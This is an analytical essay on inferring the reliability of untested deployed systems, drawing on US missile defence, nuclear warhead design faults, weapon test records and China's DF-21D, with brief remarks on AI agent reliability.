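# Judging the reliability of untested systems from the fact that they are deployed

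## What has to be shown, and what counts as indirect evidence

Governments and companies sometimes deploy a system before anyone has tested it as a whole under realistic conditions. People outside the organisation that built it must judge from indirect signs whether it works. They may know that someone chose to deploy it, roughly how many units exist, and that nothing has visibly gone wrong. This problem has long existed with nuclear weapons, which a state can keep for decades without using them. It also arises with safety-critical software, and it arose in 2025 and 2026 with AI systems released to users after little evaluation.

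The American defence against long-range missiles is a well-documented case. In December 2002 the President directed the Department of Defense to begin fielding it in 2004. Its main part, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, uses interceptors launched from Alaska and California to hit an incoming warhead in space. In April 2004, five months before the system was due to go on alert, Congress's auditors reported in GAO's *Missile Defense* (2004) that no component had yet flown in the form the crews would use. They expected the system's effectiveness to be "largely unproven" when it went on alert. The Missile Defense Agency, which was building the system, nevertheless predicted with confidence that it would protect the United States against limited attacks from Northeast Asia. Thomas Christie, the head of the Pentagon's test office, had told lawmakers in January that it was "not clear what mission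 capability will be demonstrated" before the system went on alert, according to the Arms Control Association's *Top Pentagon Official Says Missile Defense Performance Questionable Without More Tests*.

By the end of November, six interceptors were in their silos at Fort Greely, Alaska. In *Ground-Based Midcourse Defense (GMD)*, its entry on the system for that fiscal year, Christie's office judged that some limited capability likely existed, but that there had been too few tests of the whole system to describe that capability with confidence. Commanders, allies and members of Congress still had to decide how far to rely on the interceptors. Most outsiders have to make the same kind of decision without the test data that Christie's office had.

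### Reliability and the claims that resemble it

Operational reliability is the probability that a system does its job when its intended users call on it in the conditions it is meant for. The National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) similarly defines reliability as the probability that a system performs its intended function, under appropriate operating conditions, for a specified time. Operating conditions include all the inputs, environments, users and opponents that the system meets in service, so a reliability figure applies to a system in a particular use. The same interceptor may do well against a lone warhead and badly against one that travels among decoys. The figure also applies to the complete system, rather than to its separate parts. If a system needs all ten of its parts to work, and each works 99 times in 100 and fails independently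 of the others, the system works only about 90 times in 100.

People often treat evidence that a system exists, or that it can work, as evidence that it is reliable. An inspection could have confirmed that the six interceptors existed, which nobody doubted. One successful trial is enough to show capability, meaning that the system can do the job at least once. The test office accepted that the programme had shown it was technically feasible to hit a warhead in space, in tests with few other objects around the target. Showing reliability takes repeated trials in the conditions of use, and in fiscal 2003 the interceptors hit one target in two attempts.

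Safety is also separate from reliability. In a summary of a workshop on warheads, the Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) defines a weapon's reliability as the probability that it reaches its target and explodes at or near its design yield, and its safety as the prevention of accidental detonation. A warhead that could never explode would be safe by this definition, so forty years of storage without an accident are good evidence of safety but no evidence that the warhead would explode on command.

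Whether a weapon deters an opponent depends on what the opponent believes about it. A missile defence that would miss every time could still deter an attacker who believed it worked, but no defence deters an attacker who doesn't know about it. The evidence for deterrence is in the opponent's plans and behaviour. A government that is satisfied with a weapon's deterrent effect may have little reason to find out whether the weapon works, and some reason not to publish what it finds.

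The usual mistake with AI systems is to confuse capability with reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models on two benchmarks and measured how consistently they behaved across repeated runs, how well they coped with small changes in the task, and how well they predicted their own failures. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose clearly but these measures improved only a little. They use "reliability" in a different sense from the one above, because they designed their measures to be independent of accuracy. An agent that fails the same task on every run therefore gets full marks for consistency of outcome, although its operational reliability on that task is zero. Their result is a reason not to infer reliability from a rising benchmark score, but it does not give the probability that an agent will do a particular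 job.

### Developmental and operational tests

A developer tests parts, runs simulations, and tries out the assembled system with its own staff. In American defence practice this is called developmental testing. An operational test is a trial of the complete system under realistic conditions with typical users. For military equipment, *Title 10* of the U.S. Code defines it as a field test under realistic combat conditions to determine whether the equipment is effective and suitable for use in combat by typical military users. The *FY 2014 Annual Report* of the Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) specifies that crews who are hand-picked or supplied by the contractor do not count as typical users.

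One reason for the distinction is that developmental and operational tests give different results. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) examined 44 Army systems that went through both between 1995 and 2004, and concluded that estimates from developmental tests are often too optimistic. It attributed this to operators with unusual training, the absence of an enemy, scripts that the operators knew beforehand, and functions that existed only in simulation. It includes an example from Paul Ellner, an Army analyst. In the developmental test of a vehicle with a turret, the vehicle stood still, drew power from the base, and had contractor technicians at the controls. The turret accounted for 8% of the failure rate. When soldiers drove the vehicle on its own power, the turret accounted for 60.4%. Reweighting the developmental data to match the expected mix of missions had raised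 the figure only to 23.9%, less than a third of the difference.

The test office reports that, of 115 programmes that had run at least six months late, 17 had performance problems that were discovered only in operational testing, and another 32 had problems in both developmental and operational testing. The office chose these programmes because they were late, so the figures do not give the rate for weapons in general. The office also has an interest in showing that its work is useful. The figures still show that a system can finish development with serious faults that nobody has noticed.

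The other reason is that developers have motives to overlook problems. In the late 1960s critics found that the American test agencies were often subordinate to the organisations developing the weapons, and that test results almost never went directly to decision-makers. In 1971 Congress required the Pentagon to report operational test results to it, and in 1983 it set up the independent office. According to the National Research Council's 1998 panel, programme managers win promotion by getting a programme to its next milestone, so their staff have reason to hold back bad news that might delay or end it. Developers' interests can also affect how failures are counted, because the programme manager's representatives sit on the "scoring conference" of six to eight people that decides which apparent failures count.

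Under current US law, a major weapon may not go beyond low-rate production until its initial operational test is complete. The contractor's employees may not conduct that test, and an assessment based only on simulation or programme documents does not qualify. The test office must report its opinion before full production, but the opinion does not have to be favourable. The rule also governs production, and a weapon can be put into use earlier. In 2004 the Department of Defense rejected GAO's call for independent operational testing of the missile defence, arguing that no statute required it for items still in development. Congress added missile defence to the production rule by name in 2017. Since 2006, when a weapon enters operational use before full production, the law has called for the test office's report "as soon as practicable" afterwards. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found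 that the office has had less capacity for oversight since the staff cuts of 2025. An American weapon in service has therefore not necessarily passed an operational test, and an outsider may not know whether another country's weapon had one.

### Systems used once and systems in constant use

If a system has had no operational test, what an assessor can learn later depends on how it works in service. A warhead is a one-shot device that spends decades in storage and, if it is ever used, has to work for only a few seconds. The right measure is therefore a failure probability, the chance that it fails on one use. Driving software or an aircraft engine runs for hours, so the measure is a failure rate, the number of failures per hour of operation. Aviation authorities, for instance, aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A rate converts easily into a probability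 for a given task. At one failure per 10,000 hours, a ten-hour journey has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure. Converting a probability into a rate is of little use for a device with almost no operating time.

How faults come to light matters more than the units themselves. Bierbaum points out in *A Conceptual Model for "Inherent Reliability" for Nuclear Weapons* that when machines are in constant use, the bad ones get removed because they fail early and the owner notices. Defective warheads stay in the stockpile until someone draws a sample and tests it. On average it takes 100 tests to find a defect that affects 1% of units, and 1,000 for one that affects 0.1%, provided that the test can reveal the defect. American engineers have sometimes found very large defects late in a weapon's life. In some of these cases the earlier tests could not have detected the fault, and in others it appeared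 only under a narrow range of conditions that the tests seldom covered.

Bierbaum, an analyst at Sandia National Laboratories, distinguishes the inherent reliability of a stockpile, which nobody ever knows, from the estimated reliability. Uneventful years in storage add nothing to the estimate, while ageing may be lowering the inherent reliability. Even the United States, which tests samples, tests them incompletely. According to NTI's *Safe, Secure, Reliable Nuclear Weapons*, Sandia takes about 13 weapons from each family and removes the part that makes a nuclear explosion possible. The National Academies concluded that the explosive tests of earlier decades were too few to give a statistical basis for confidence.

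AI agents are closer to the engine than to the warhead. Each task is a separate demand, but a popular agent receives so many tasks that, if someone checks the results, a record of its performance builds up within days.

### Deployment evidence and how to weigh it

A system is deployed once its users have it and can put it to real use, whether or not they have done so. Deployment evidence is whatever an outsider can learn from that fact and its consequences without an operational test. It comes in three kinds:

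- **The decision to deploy.** Someone with more information than the outsider judged the system good enough, or had other reasons to field it.
- **The number of units.** A large stock may reflect confidence, and it offers some protection against random failures of single units. It offers none against a shared design fault, a defect present in every copy, which makes all of them fail under the same conditions.
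- **The service record.** This means the uses, failures and successes since deployment. Its weight depends on exposure: the number of uses, hours or miles in which a failure could have occurred and somebody would have seen it. Some safety standards accept a claim that a product is "proven in use", meaning that enough trouble-free service can stand in for other evidence.

Bayes' rule gives the weight of any such item. In its odds form it reads:

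posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the system is reliable before the evidence comes in. They should start from the base rate, which is how often comparable systems turned out to be reliable. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the system is reliable than if it is not. Suppose half of comparable systems proved reliable, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. If an organisation deploys 90% of its reliable designs and 60% of its unreliable ones, the likelihood ratio of a decision to deploy is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. The odds become 1.5 to 1, and the probability of reliability rises from 50% to 60%. If the organisation would deploy reliable and unreliable designs equally often, the ratio is 1 and the decision is no evidence of reliability either way.

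An assessor can multiply the likelihood ratios for several items of evidence only if the items are independent given whether the system is reliable. Often they are not. A single political decision may determine both the deployment and the number of units, so treating these as separate evidence would count that decision twice and exaggerate what it shows.

Trials and service records also let us calculate a confidence bound without prior odds. The bound is the highest failure probability consistent with the observations at a stated confidence level. Slides from Sandia National Laboratories (2018) give the example of ten tests without a failure. The observed failure rate is zero, but at 90% confidence the failure probability could be as high as 0.20, because a device that fails one time in five still has about a one in ten chance of passing all ten tests. After a million tests without a failure,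 the bound falls to 2.3 in a million.

### Stating the claim

Both calculations need a definite claim, and "it is operational" is too vague because it can be true of a weapon that fails half the time. According to DAU's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a system generally reaches what the Pentagon calls initial operational capability when some of the units due to receive it have it and can use and maintain it.

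The US Energy Department's definition for warheads is much better. *DOE Nuclear Weapon Reliability Definition*, a Sandia paper, summarises it as the probability of achieving the specified yield at the target, throughout the weapon's lifetime and across all the environments between stockpile and target, provided that the weapon receives the proper inputs. That fixes the task and the conditions, and it openly leaves out failures that begin with a wrong input. A full claim adds a number and a level of confidence. For the interceptors of 2004 it might have read:

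> When the system's regular military crew fires one interceptor at one long-range missile launched from Northeast Asia with no more than two simple decoys, at any hour and in any season, the warhead has at most a 0.3 probability of surviving, at 95% confidence.

The figures are invented, but every part of the sentence is necessary. The Missile Defense Agency's performance goals did not specify the number and type of decoys assumed, and GAO complained that nobody could fully understand the system's capability without that information. Averaging results across conditions can also obscure a failure in some of them. When the Navy tested a helicopter targeting system against small fast boats, the pooled results suggested that it met its requirements, but a more detailed analysis showed that it fell far short of them in one set of conditions.

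Because the claim has a number and a confidence level, we can see how far the evidence falls short. One hit in two attempts gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.97 on the failure probability, whereas the claim requires 0.3. Neither attempt used the interceptor that went into the silos.

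## Start from how often deployed designs proved faulty

Bayes' rule requires prior odds, and the best source for them is the record of comparable systems. That record is unusually good for nuclear warheads because the United States kept testing its designs explosively after deploying them. Several times it found that a deployed warhead did not work as its designers had expected.

Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987) collected these cases in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture*. All three worked at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which shared the design of American warheads with Los Alamos. They reported that one third of the designs deployed since 1958 had needed nuclear tests after deployment to resolve problems. In three quarters of those cases, nuclear testing had also revealed the problem. Six of Livermore's 16 designs and nine of Los Alamos's 25 were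 affected, a total of 15 of 41, or 37%.

The three-quarters figure matters most when judging a country that does not test. Without those later tests, the Americans would have known of problems in only about four of the fifteen designs, or roughly one deployed design in eleven. Even fifteen may be too low. A design usually had fewer than ten nuclear tests in total, including those during development, so testing may have missed some faults.

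### Sorting the fifteen designs

A design that needed a test would not necessarily have failed in use. Accident safety was at least part of the problem in nine of the fifteen designs. For one of them, a warhead that the Livermore report calls WXX because its name was secret, the only concern was whether an accident could cause a nuclear explosion. Some advocates of testing have blurred the difference between needing a test and failing in use. Owens, for example, states in *U.S. Nuclear Testing*, a Heritage Foundation paper, that over a third of designs have "suffered" reliability problems.

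The table groups the designs by the most serious effect on performance that Miller and colleagues describe.

| Kind of problem | Designs | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|
| Outright failure to perform | W52, W47 | Yield too low for military use (W52); a large share of duds (W47) |
| Weakening through radioactive ageing | W45, B43, B28/W49, W44, W50, B57, W59 | Half the expected yield in tests of the W45 and B43; concern about the rest |
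| Other loss of performance, found or feared after deployment | W68, W84, B61 | Decaying explosive (W68); low yield in a test (W84); sensitivity to cold (B61) |
| Accident safety alone | WXX | None described |
| Problem known or caught before deployment | W79, W80 | Shortfall that the designers accepted (W79); failure in the cold, corrected first (W80) |

Seven of the fifteen designs had the same ageing problem. Their designers had underestimated how much radioactive decay inside a warhead would affect its performance. Los Alamos fired an old B43 bomb to see whether such bombs could stay in service longer, and the low yield was a shock, partly because the result applied to all similar weapons. A design fault normally affects every copy of one design, but this one affected several designs because their designers shared a wrong belief. The fifteen designs therefore represent far fewer than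 fifteen independent mistakes.

### Three warheads that experts trusted

The W52 was the warhead for Sergeant, an Army missile. In 1959, when it was nearly ready for production, two accidental explosions at Los Alamos killed six people. The W52 used the type of explosive that caused the accidents, so the laboratory replaced it with one that was safer but somewhat less energetic. Because the United States held no nuclear tests during the moratorium of 1958 to 1961, the designers had to check the change with computer calculations and non-nuclear experiments. They were so confident in the result that they did not test the warhead promptly when the moratorium ended, and it entered service in April 1962. When Los Alamos finally tested it, it gave only a fraction of its expected yield, too little to be militarily acceptable. The laboratory redesigned it and successfully tested the new version within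 three months.

The W47 was the warhead for Polaris, the Navy's submarine-launched missile. Livermore had not made the warhead's basic design safe in an accident before the moratorium began, and could not then run the tests needed to do so, so it added a mechanical safety device. Such devices had worked in other weapons, and the designers had every confidence in this one. Over time, corrosion stopped it from fully releasing when the warhead was armed. The fault appeared in a large number of the warheads sampled, which meant that a large fraction of all W47s would be duds, and the number was growing with age. Livermore had to replace the part of the warhead that needed the device. Ordinary sampling was enough to expose the fault, but Livermore used a nuclear test to certify the replacement.

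The W45 served in the Navy's Terrier missile, the Army's Little John missile and a demolition charge. Livermore developed it partly during the moratorium, and it entered service in 1962. The designers knew some of its material would decay and could calculate the rate fairly easily, but they had no reason to think the decay would seriously affect the explosion. A test under aged conditions gave half the expected yield. The laboratory then needed five tests to establish what yield the different versions would give and how to maintain them. The W45 also had an explosive that deformed permanently with age, which required a new design and another test.

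Miller and colleagues say experts thought each of the problem designs was reliable and adequately tested when it entered service. This is overstated for the W79, which they say Livermore knowingly deployed with less capability than originally required, but it fits the W52, W47 and W45. The people who knew most about those three warheads were wrong about them, so their confidence cannot have been strong evidence that they were reliable.

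### A cautious and a severe reading

A cautious count includes only designs that the record clearly shows would have failed in many or all cases. Two of the 41 designs qualify, the W52 and the W47, or about 5%. If the designs were independent, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. The shared ageing problem makes the uncertainty wider than that.

A severe count includes every design with an actual or suspected loss of performance that was discovered only after deployment. This excludes the WXX, W79 and W80 from the fifteen, leaving 12 of 41, or 29%.

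What counts as a failure depends on the claim being judged. The Energy Department's definition of reliability requires a warhead to reach its specified yield, so a warhead that produces half of it has failed. By that definition, the W45 and B43 count as failures along with the W52 and W47, which makes 4 of 41 designs, or about 10%. Someone asking only whether a city would survive an attack would not count a half-yield explosion as a failure.

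If any problem counts as a fault, every design is faulty. *Stockpile surveillance*, by Johnson, Keller and colleagues, notes that inspectors had found problems in every weapon type expected to be in the stockpile in 2000. But most problems are minor. *No Serious Problems* (Mello 1995), a review for the campaign group Tri-Valley CAREs, summarises a Sandia study of about 300 problems over thirty years. Half had no effect on reliability, and at least another 40% had only a slight effect. Fewer than 10% would have cut the probability of reaching the certified yield by a tenth or more.

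The failure rate per weapon tested looks far more reassuring than the rate per design. GAO's *Improvements Needed to DOE's Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Surveillance Program* (1996) reports that the Energy Department had tested about 14,000 weapons since 1958, and that about 1.3% of the tests had identified failures. Of some 2,400 findings, 370 either lowered a weapon's reliability rating or led to some action, and 118 of those resulted in retrofits or major design changes. The tests were mostly of individual weapons with the nuclear parts removed, or of components in a laboratory. They could find a broken switch but could not have shown that a W52 in perfect condition would produce too small an explosion. Someone judging whether an untested design is sound should therefore use the rate per design.

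### Did the designs fail because nobody had tested them enough?

The Livermore report was part of a political argument. Six members of Congress had asked the laboratory to let one of its physicists, Ray Kidder, study whether the United States could keep its warheads reliable without nuclear tests. The director agreed and commissioned a separate report from Miller, the associate director responsible for defence systems. Miller and his co-authors argued that testing had to continue. Because their laboratory's work depended on testing, they had good reason to present the record as one of constant trouble.

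Kidder's study came out in the same month and drew the opposite conclusion. *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons* reviews 14 designs often cited as evidence against a test ban, and finds that they have "little if any relevance" to the reliability of the stockpile of 1987. Nine of the cases dated from the 1960s. Mello, who quotes the study at length, reports that Kidder blamed the rush to build and deploy weapons during the moratorium, which produced a stockpile "very poorly tested by today's standards". The other five came to light in the 1980s, and Kidder traced those to gaps in testing as well:

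- In two cases the weapons that came off the production line differed from the prototypes, and nobody had tested the production version.
- In two more, nobody had tested the weapon after the rough conditions it would meet between storage and target.
- In the last, the laboratory had to replace an explosive that no other weapon used. Nobody had tested the original explosive adequately, and it did not work properly.

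In each of the first two pairs, one design worked when somebody finally tested it and the other did not. Kidder also found that only one weapon in the stockpile's history, the W68, had developed reliability problems after more than four years in service. In an earlier paper that year, *Stockpile reliability and nuclear test bans*, he argued that the W45, W47 and W52 had not been adequately tested before they entered the stockpile.

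The record of successive designs supports him. By the Livermore report's own count, half of the ten new designs deployed by 1964 developed problems that only further nuclear tests could resolve. Three of the 11 newest designs in the 1987 arsenal had needed additional tests, and only one of those, the W84, had surprised its designers after deployment. The newer designs' shorter time in service probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, since most of the known faults appeared early.

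Later reviews supported Kidder on the main question. The National Academies concluded in 2002 that almost all the problems cited either could be corrected without nuclear tests or reflected inadequate testing during development. According to the Academies, the observed failures occurred within three years of a weapon's entry into service. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) found that the technical means of maintaining the stockpile without nuclear explosions were better than the 2002 review had expected. Miller and his co-authors had warned that the necessary judgement might decay within three to five years of a halt in testing, and by 2012 the halt had lasted nearly twenty years.

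They had a reasonable reply to the charge of inadequate testing. No weapon is ever "thoroughly tested", they wrote, because no budget allows a test in every condition. It is also easy to call a test programme inadequate once the weapon has failed. The designers of the W45 thought they had tested enough. But some gaps were visible beforehand. Anyone at Los Alamos could have said in April 1962 that nobody had ever exploded the W52 with its new explosive. An outsider can likewise ask of any system whether anyone has tested the version in service.

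The two sides were arguing about a stockpile with decades of nuclear testing behind it. Kidder's account is the more convincing one for that stockpile, and it implies a lower rate of faulty designs. The same account implies a higher rate for a system that has had no realistic test, because if the faults came from gaps in testing, a design with no full test has the largest possible gap. The National Academies, which saw no need for further tests of existing warheads, also advised against adding new designs to the stockpile without testing them.

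### Other weapons

Warheads are a narrow class, so a rate from other systems helps. *Cost of Unsuitability* (Lo, Balaban and colleagues, 2008), a study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, reports that testers rated 36 (26%) of the 136 systems that went through operational testing between 1984 and 2006 as unsuitable. DOT&E's annual report for fiscal 2004 counts 36 of 126 since 1983, or about 29%. In fiscal 2004 alone, the office judged seven of 14 systems unsuitable and two ineffective.

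A weapon rated "unsuitable" may still work, because the rating covers safety, availability, ease of maintenance and compatibility with other equipment as well as reliability. IDA names substandard reliability as a frequent and significant factor in these ratings, but poor reliability can raise costs without causing missions to fail. In its operational test, the F-22 fighter averaged half an hour of flight between unscheduled repairs. The requirement was an hour and a half once the fleet had matured, and Lo and colleagues projected that experience alone would raise the figure to only about 43 minutes. An F-22 that needs frequent repair can still win a fight, and the Pentagon allowed full-rate production while engineers worked on the problem.

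This rate is in one way more useful than the warhead figures for judging a system that skipped its operational test. It shows how systems performed in realistic trials after they had come through development and their developers had put them forward for testing. An untested system is at the same stage but has not had the trial. However, the figure is nearly twenty years old and comes from one country's rules and test office.

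### Using the rate without counting deployment twice

The warhead rates describe designs that the United States had chosen to deploy, so they already reflect whatever evidence the decision to deploy provides, good or bad, about a typical design. On the severe reading, 29 designs were sound and 12 were not. The prior odds that a deployed design is sound are therefore 29 to 12, or about 2.4 to 1, which is a probability of 71%.

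Suppose an assessor now multiplies these odds by 1.5, the likelihood ratio for a decision to deploy in the earlier invented example. The odds rise to 3.6 to 1 and the probability to 78%, but the extra seven points come from counting the same decision twice. A likelihood ratio for deployment applies to a base rate for all designs, including those that never entered service. If the base rate covers only deployed designs, the decision can shift the odds only if it differed from the decisions behind the other 41, for example because it was made under a much harder political deadline.

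The unsuitability rate, by contrast, covers systems that reached an operational test, whether or not a service later deployed them. Deployment could therefore, in principle, be some further evidence that a system is suitable. The F-22 suggests that this evidence would be weak, and in fiscal 2004 DOT&E complained that more systems were being fielded despite being unsuitable as tested.

### Adjusting the rate for an untested design

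Nearly all the American warheads had undergone nuclear tests during development, and those tests removed some faults before deployment. The W80 is an example: a test in the cold revealed a failure just as the warhead was ready to enter service. The rate for deployed designs is therefore what remained after this filter. If tests catch a share *c* of faulty designs, and the designers then repair them, the rate before testing is:

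rate without tests = rate after tests / (1 − *c*)

Using the middle figure of 10%, the rate without tests would have been 20% if the tests caught half of the faulty designs, and 50% if they caught four in five. Nobody has measured *c*, and the formula assumes that every repair worked, so these numbers only illustrate the size of the adjustment. The designs of the moratorium years, which had some testing but not enough, offer a rough check. Half of the new designs deployed by 1964 ran into serious problems, although some of those problems concerned accident safety.

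A simple design with wide margins deserves a smaller increase. Miller and colleagues report few problems in the stockpile before 1958 and attribute this partly to the relative simplicity of the early weapons, though many of those weapons retired before faults had time to appear. They also say their laboratory usually predicted a new device's yield correctly at its first test because designers put "fat", or extra margin, into the first version. Problems arose when designers trimmed the margins to fit a particular missile or added safety features. An untested warhead designed to fit tightly into a small missile is therefore more worrying than a heavy one with wide margins.

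Without later tests, faults can also last longer. The American rates count designs that were faulty at some time, and the laboratories repaired the faults they found. If the United States had never resumed testing, it might have kept the original W52 until it retired the missile. In a country that never tests, a comparable fault could last for the weapon's whole life.

We also cannot assume that a low defect rate in the past will continue. *Science Based Stockpile Stewardship* points out that defects in American warheads accumulated at less than 1% per quarter century, which in purely statistical terms implies a lifetime of more than two thousand years. That figure is not credible, because small changes can build up unnoticed and then cause a sudden failure.

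For an untested warhead of similar complexity, a reasonable starting estimate of the chance of a serious design fault is between one in five and one in two. This range is a judgement based on a small and untidy record, and assessors should adjust it for what they know about the design's margins and its makers' experience. If the chance is one in three, the prior odds that the design is sound are 2 to 1. These odds differ from operational reliability because individual units of a sound design can still fail, and some W47s would have worked despite the design's fault.

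## Ask what the decision to deploy reveals

A base rate covers a whole class of systems. An outsider usually also knows that one particular government or company chose to put this system into service, and may treat that choice as a kind of expert opinion. The argument goes like this:

1. The deployer knows more about the system than we do.
2. It would not deploy a system that does not work.
3. It has deployed this one.
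4. So the system probably works.

A deployer usually knows more than outsiders because it has the test data and the engineers, but that advantage covers only what it has tested. This is why insiders were wrong about the W52 and W47 warheads. In 2003 a Pentagon undersecretary predicted that the American missile defence would have an effectiveness "in the 90 percent range". Grego (2025) points out in *A House of Dynamite Gets It Right* that nobody had yet tested anything except prototypes. The undersecretary therefore had no secret test results for the finished interceptor.

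The people who decide to deploy a system may also not know what others in their organisation know about it. *Big Dreams Still Need Oversight*, a paper on missile defence by the watchdog group POGO, gives the example of the Bradley, an armoured troop carrier. When the Bradley was approved for full production in 1979, limited tests had already shown that its armour could not protect the soldiers inside from hostile fire. Congress's auditors later found that key decision-makers never received this information.

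The claim that nobody would deploy a system that doesn't work depends on the deployer's standard. According to POGO, the Pentagon's attitude in 2002 was that any missile defence, however limited, was better than none. An editorial in SpaceNews attributes the same view to staunch advocates of missile defence. This view may be good policy, since a poor defence could still stop a warhead. But a government that holds it will deploy both good and bad systems.

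Even the fact of deployment can be unclear. *China Deploys World’s First Long-Range, Land-Based ‘Carrier Killer’* (Erickson and Collins, 2010) distinguishes three stages. In the first, a weapon may be available for use although the force still lacks some of the necessary people and equipment. The second is initial operational capability. The third is full operational capability, when every unit due to receive the weapon has it and can use and maintain it. These are American terms, and an outsider has to guess which one fits a foreign weapon.

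### The choice as a likelihood ratio

Let *p* be the prior probability that the system is reliable, *a* the chance that this organisation would deploy it if it is reliable, and *b* the chance that it would deploy it if it is not. Then:

probability of reliability, given deployment = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

The likelihood ratio is *a*/*b*, where *a* is the share of reliable systems that the organisation deploys and *b* is the share of unreliable ones. Suppose that half of the systems considered for deployment are reliable. If the organisation deploys 90% of the reliable ones and 30% of the unreliable ones, the ratio is 3, and learning that a system was deployed raises the probability that it is reliable from 50% to 75%. If it deploys 95% and 90%, the ratio is about 1.06 and the probability rises only to 51%. Because the size of the increase depends on how the organisation decides, evidence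 about its decision rule matters more than the deployment itself.

Most of that evidence should be about *b*, because *a* cannot exceed 1 and so the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/*b*. If an organisation deploys 30% of its bad systems, the ratio is at most about 3.3, even if it deploys every good one. For a ratio of 10, it would have to stop at least 90% of its bad systems.

Outsiders often don't know what kind of organisation they are dealing with. If the two just described are equally likely, a reliable system has a 92.5% chance of being deployed on average, and an unreliable one 60%. The ratio is then 1.54, and the probability that a deployed system is reliable is 61%. Deployment also makes it more likely that the organisation is the one that deploys nearly everything.

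### What to find out about the deployer

Several motives raise *b*. A government that wants a weapon for deterrence gains by deploying it early and making sure the opponent knows. Deadlines also raise *b*. The US Air Force rushed to deploy the B-1B bomber by 1986, and according to POGO it had received more than half the fleet before anyone began testing the aircraft's defensive electronics. The threat-warning system and the radar-jamming system turned out to jam each other. Orders to adopt AI models by a set date weaken the evidence in the same way.

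Money already spent can keep a bad system going. In 1982 the US Army learned from a demonstration that the radar fire control of its Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun did not work reliably. It still exercised production options that year and the next, for 146 guns in all. Rivalry can also speed up a decision to deploy. In 1998 a commission reported that the United States had underestimated the missile threat from other countries, and a year later Congress committed the country to deploying a national missile defence as soon as the technology allowed.

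Finally, the deployer may face no penalty for failure. In January 2002 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld exempted missile defence from the rule that a new weapon must meet set technical requirements before operational testing and purchase, so the system had no official requirements that it could fail to meet.

Other features lower *b*. The most useful is a record of cancelling bad systems. The Pentagon cancelled the Sergeant York in 1985, though only after spending more than a billion dollars on it. In 1988 the Defense Secretary cut the first order for the C-17 transport aircraft from 40 to 10 because operational testing had not begun. Secretive governments rarely announce cancellations, so a lack of known cases does not show that they never cancel anything. Liability also lowers *b*, because a company that must compensate the victims of a failure has a reason to hold back a doubtful product.

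A deployer that gives up its alternatives also shows more confidence than one that keeps a backup. In *The China Anti-Ship Ballistic Missile (ASBM) Bookshelf*, Erickson (2020) infers that China has "great confidence" in the DF-26, a missile with a range of about 4,000 km, partly because China did not hedge with other missiles of similar range. This is better evidence than deployment alone, but the DF-26 also strikes targets on land, with nuclear or conventional warheads, so China could rely on it heavily without being sure that it can hit a ship.

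A deployer's willingness to put its own people at risk is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because the people who decide are often not the people at risk. Many soldiers chose to ride on top of the carrier that preceded the Bradley because its armour was so thin, and their choice was good evidence about that armour because they bore the risk themselves. The Army deployed the Bradley in 1983 but did not fire live weapons at it until 1985, so its decision to put soldiers inside was not good evidence that the armour would protect them. The tests showed that the Bradley was highly vulnerable to anti-armour weapons.

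### China's DF-21D

The DF-21D is a ballistic missile that China developed to hit aircraft carriers more than 1,500 km away. China appears to have begun work on it after the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, when the United States sent two carrier groups to the area. To hit a carrier, Chinese forces must find it, track it, pass its position to the launcher and fire in time. The warhead must then find the ship. A carrier moving at 34 miles an hour covers nearly six miles in ten minutes. An operational test would have to include all these steps.

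In December 2010 Admiral Robert Willard, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told a Japanese newspaper that the missile had reached about the equivalent of initial operational capability. The interviewer asked about tests against moving ships. "We have not seen an over-water test of the entire system," Willard replied, though he thought China had developed and tested the component parts.

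Erickson and Collins concluded from the missile's deployment that China "must have" tested it rigorously. That assumes China would not have deployed it without such tests, which is what an assessor needs to find out. Anyone who then treated the inferred tests as further evidence would be counting the deployment twice. Erickson and Collins were more cautious about the missile's performance, which they thought "difficult if not impossible to determine" under realistic conditions. They also warned, correctly, that a lack of published tests does not prove that none took place.

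A careful analyst in 2010 could have said that Chinese units probably had the missile and that its parts probably worked, but there was no public evidence that the whole system could hit a moving ship. China stood to gain deterrence even from an unfinished missile, so it would have been hard to defend a likelihood ratio much above 1 for deployment as evidence that the system worked.

In July 2011 General Chen Bingde of the Chinese General Staff said the missile was "still in the research stage". The remark is some evidence that the missile was not ready, because a government bluffing to deter an opponent would be unlikely to say this, although a government hiding a finished weapon might.

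By 2013 American commanders were telling Congress that China had begun deploying the missile. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *China's Carrier Killer* (2013) reported their statements alongside other analysts' doubts. Jan van Tol, a retired Navy captain, had seen no report of a test against any moving target, let alone one at sea with other ships around it. The only sign of testing was a report that satellite photographs showed two large craters in a 650-foot shape in the Gobi Desert. The Pentagon did not know whether China could get accurate targeting data to its launchers in time for strikes beyond the chain of islands from Japan to the Philippines. An analyst could now be surer that China had deployed the missile, and slightly surer that it could hit a stationary object the size of a carrier, but had no more reason than in 2010 to believe it could hit a moving ship.

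China fired six anti-ship ballistic missiles into the South China Sea in June 2019, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China’s Anti-Ship Ballistic Missile Capability in the South China Sea* (2021), and fired more on 26 August 2020. Chinese reports of the August launch mentioned one DF-21D and one DF-26B, while American officials counted four. A note by the think tank CSIS, *China Launches Antiship Ballistic Missiles in Test*, said that nobody had publicly disclosed a live-fire test against a moving ship. That November the *South China Morning Post* reported that Wang Xiangsui, a retired Chinese colonel, had told a closed meeting that both missiles hit a moving ship near the Paracel Islands.

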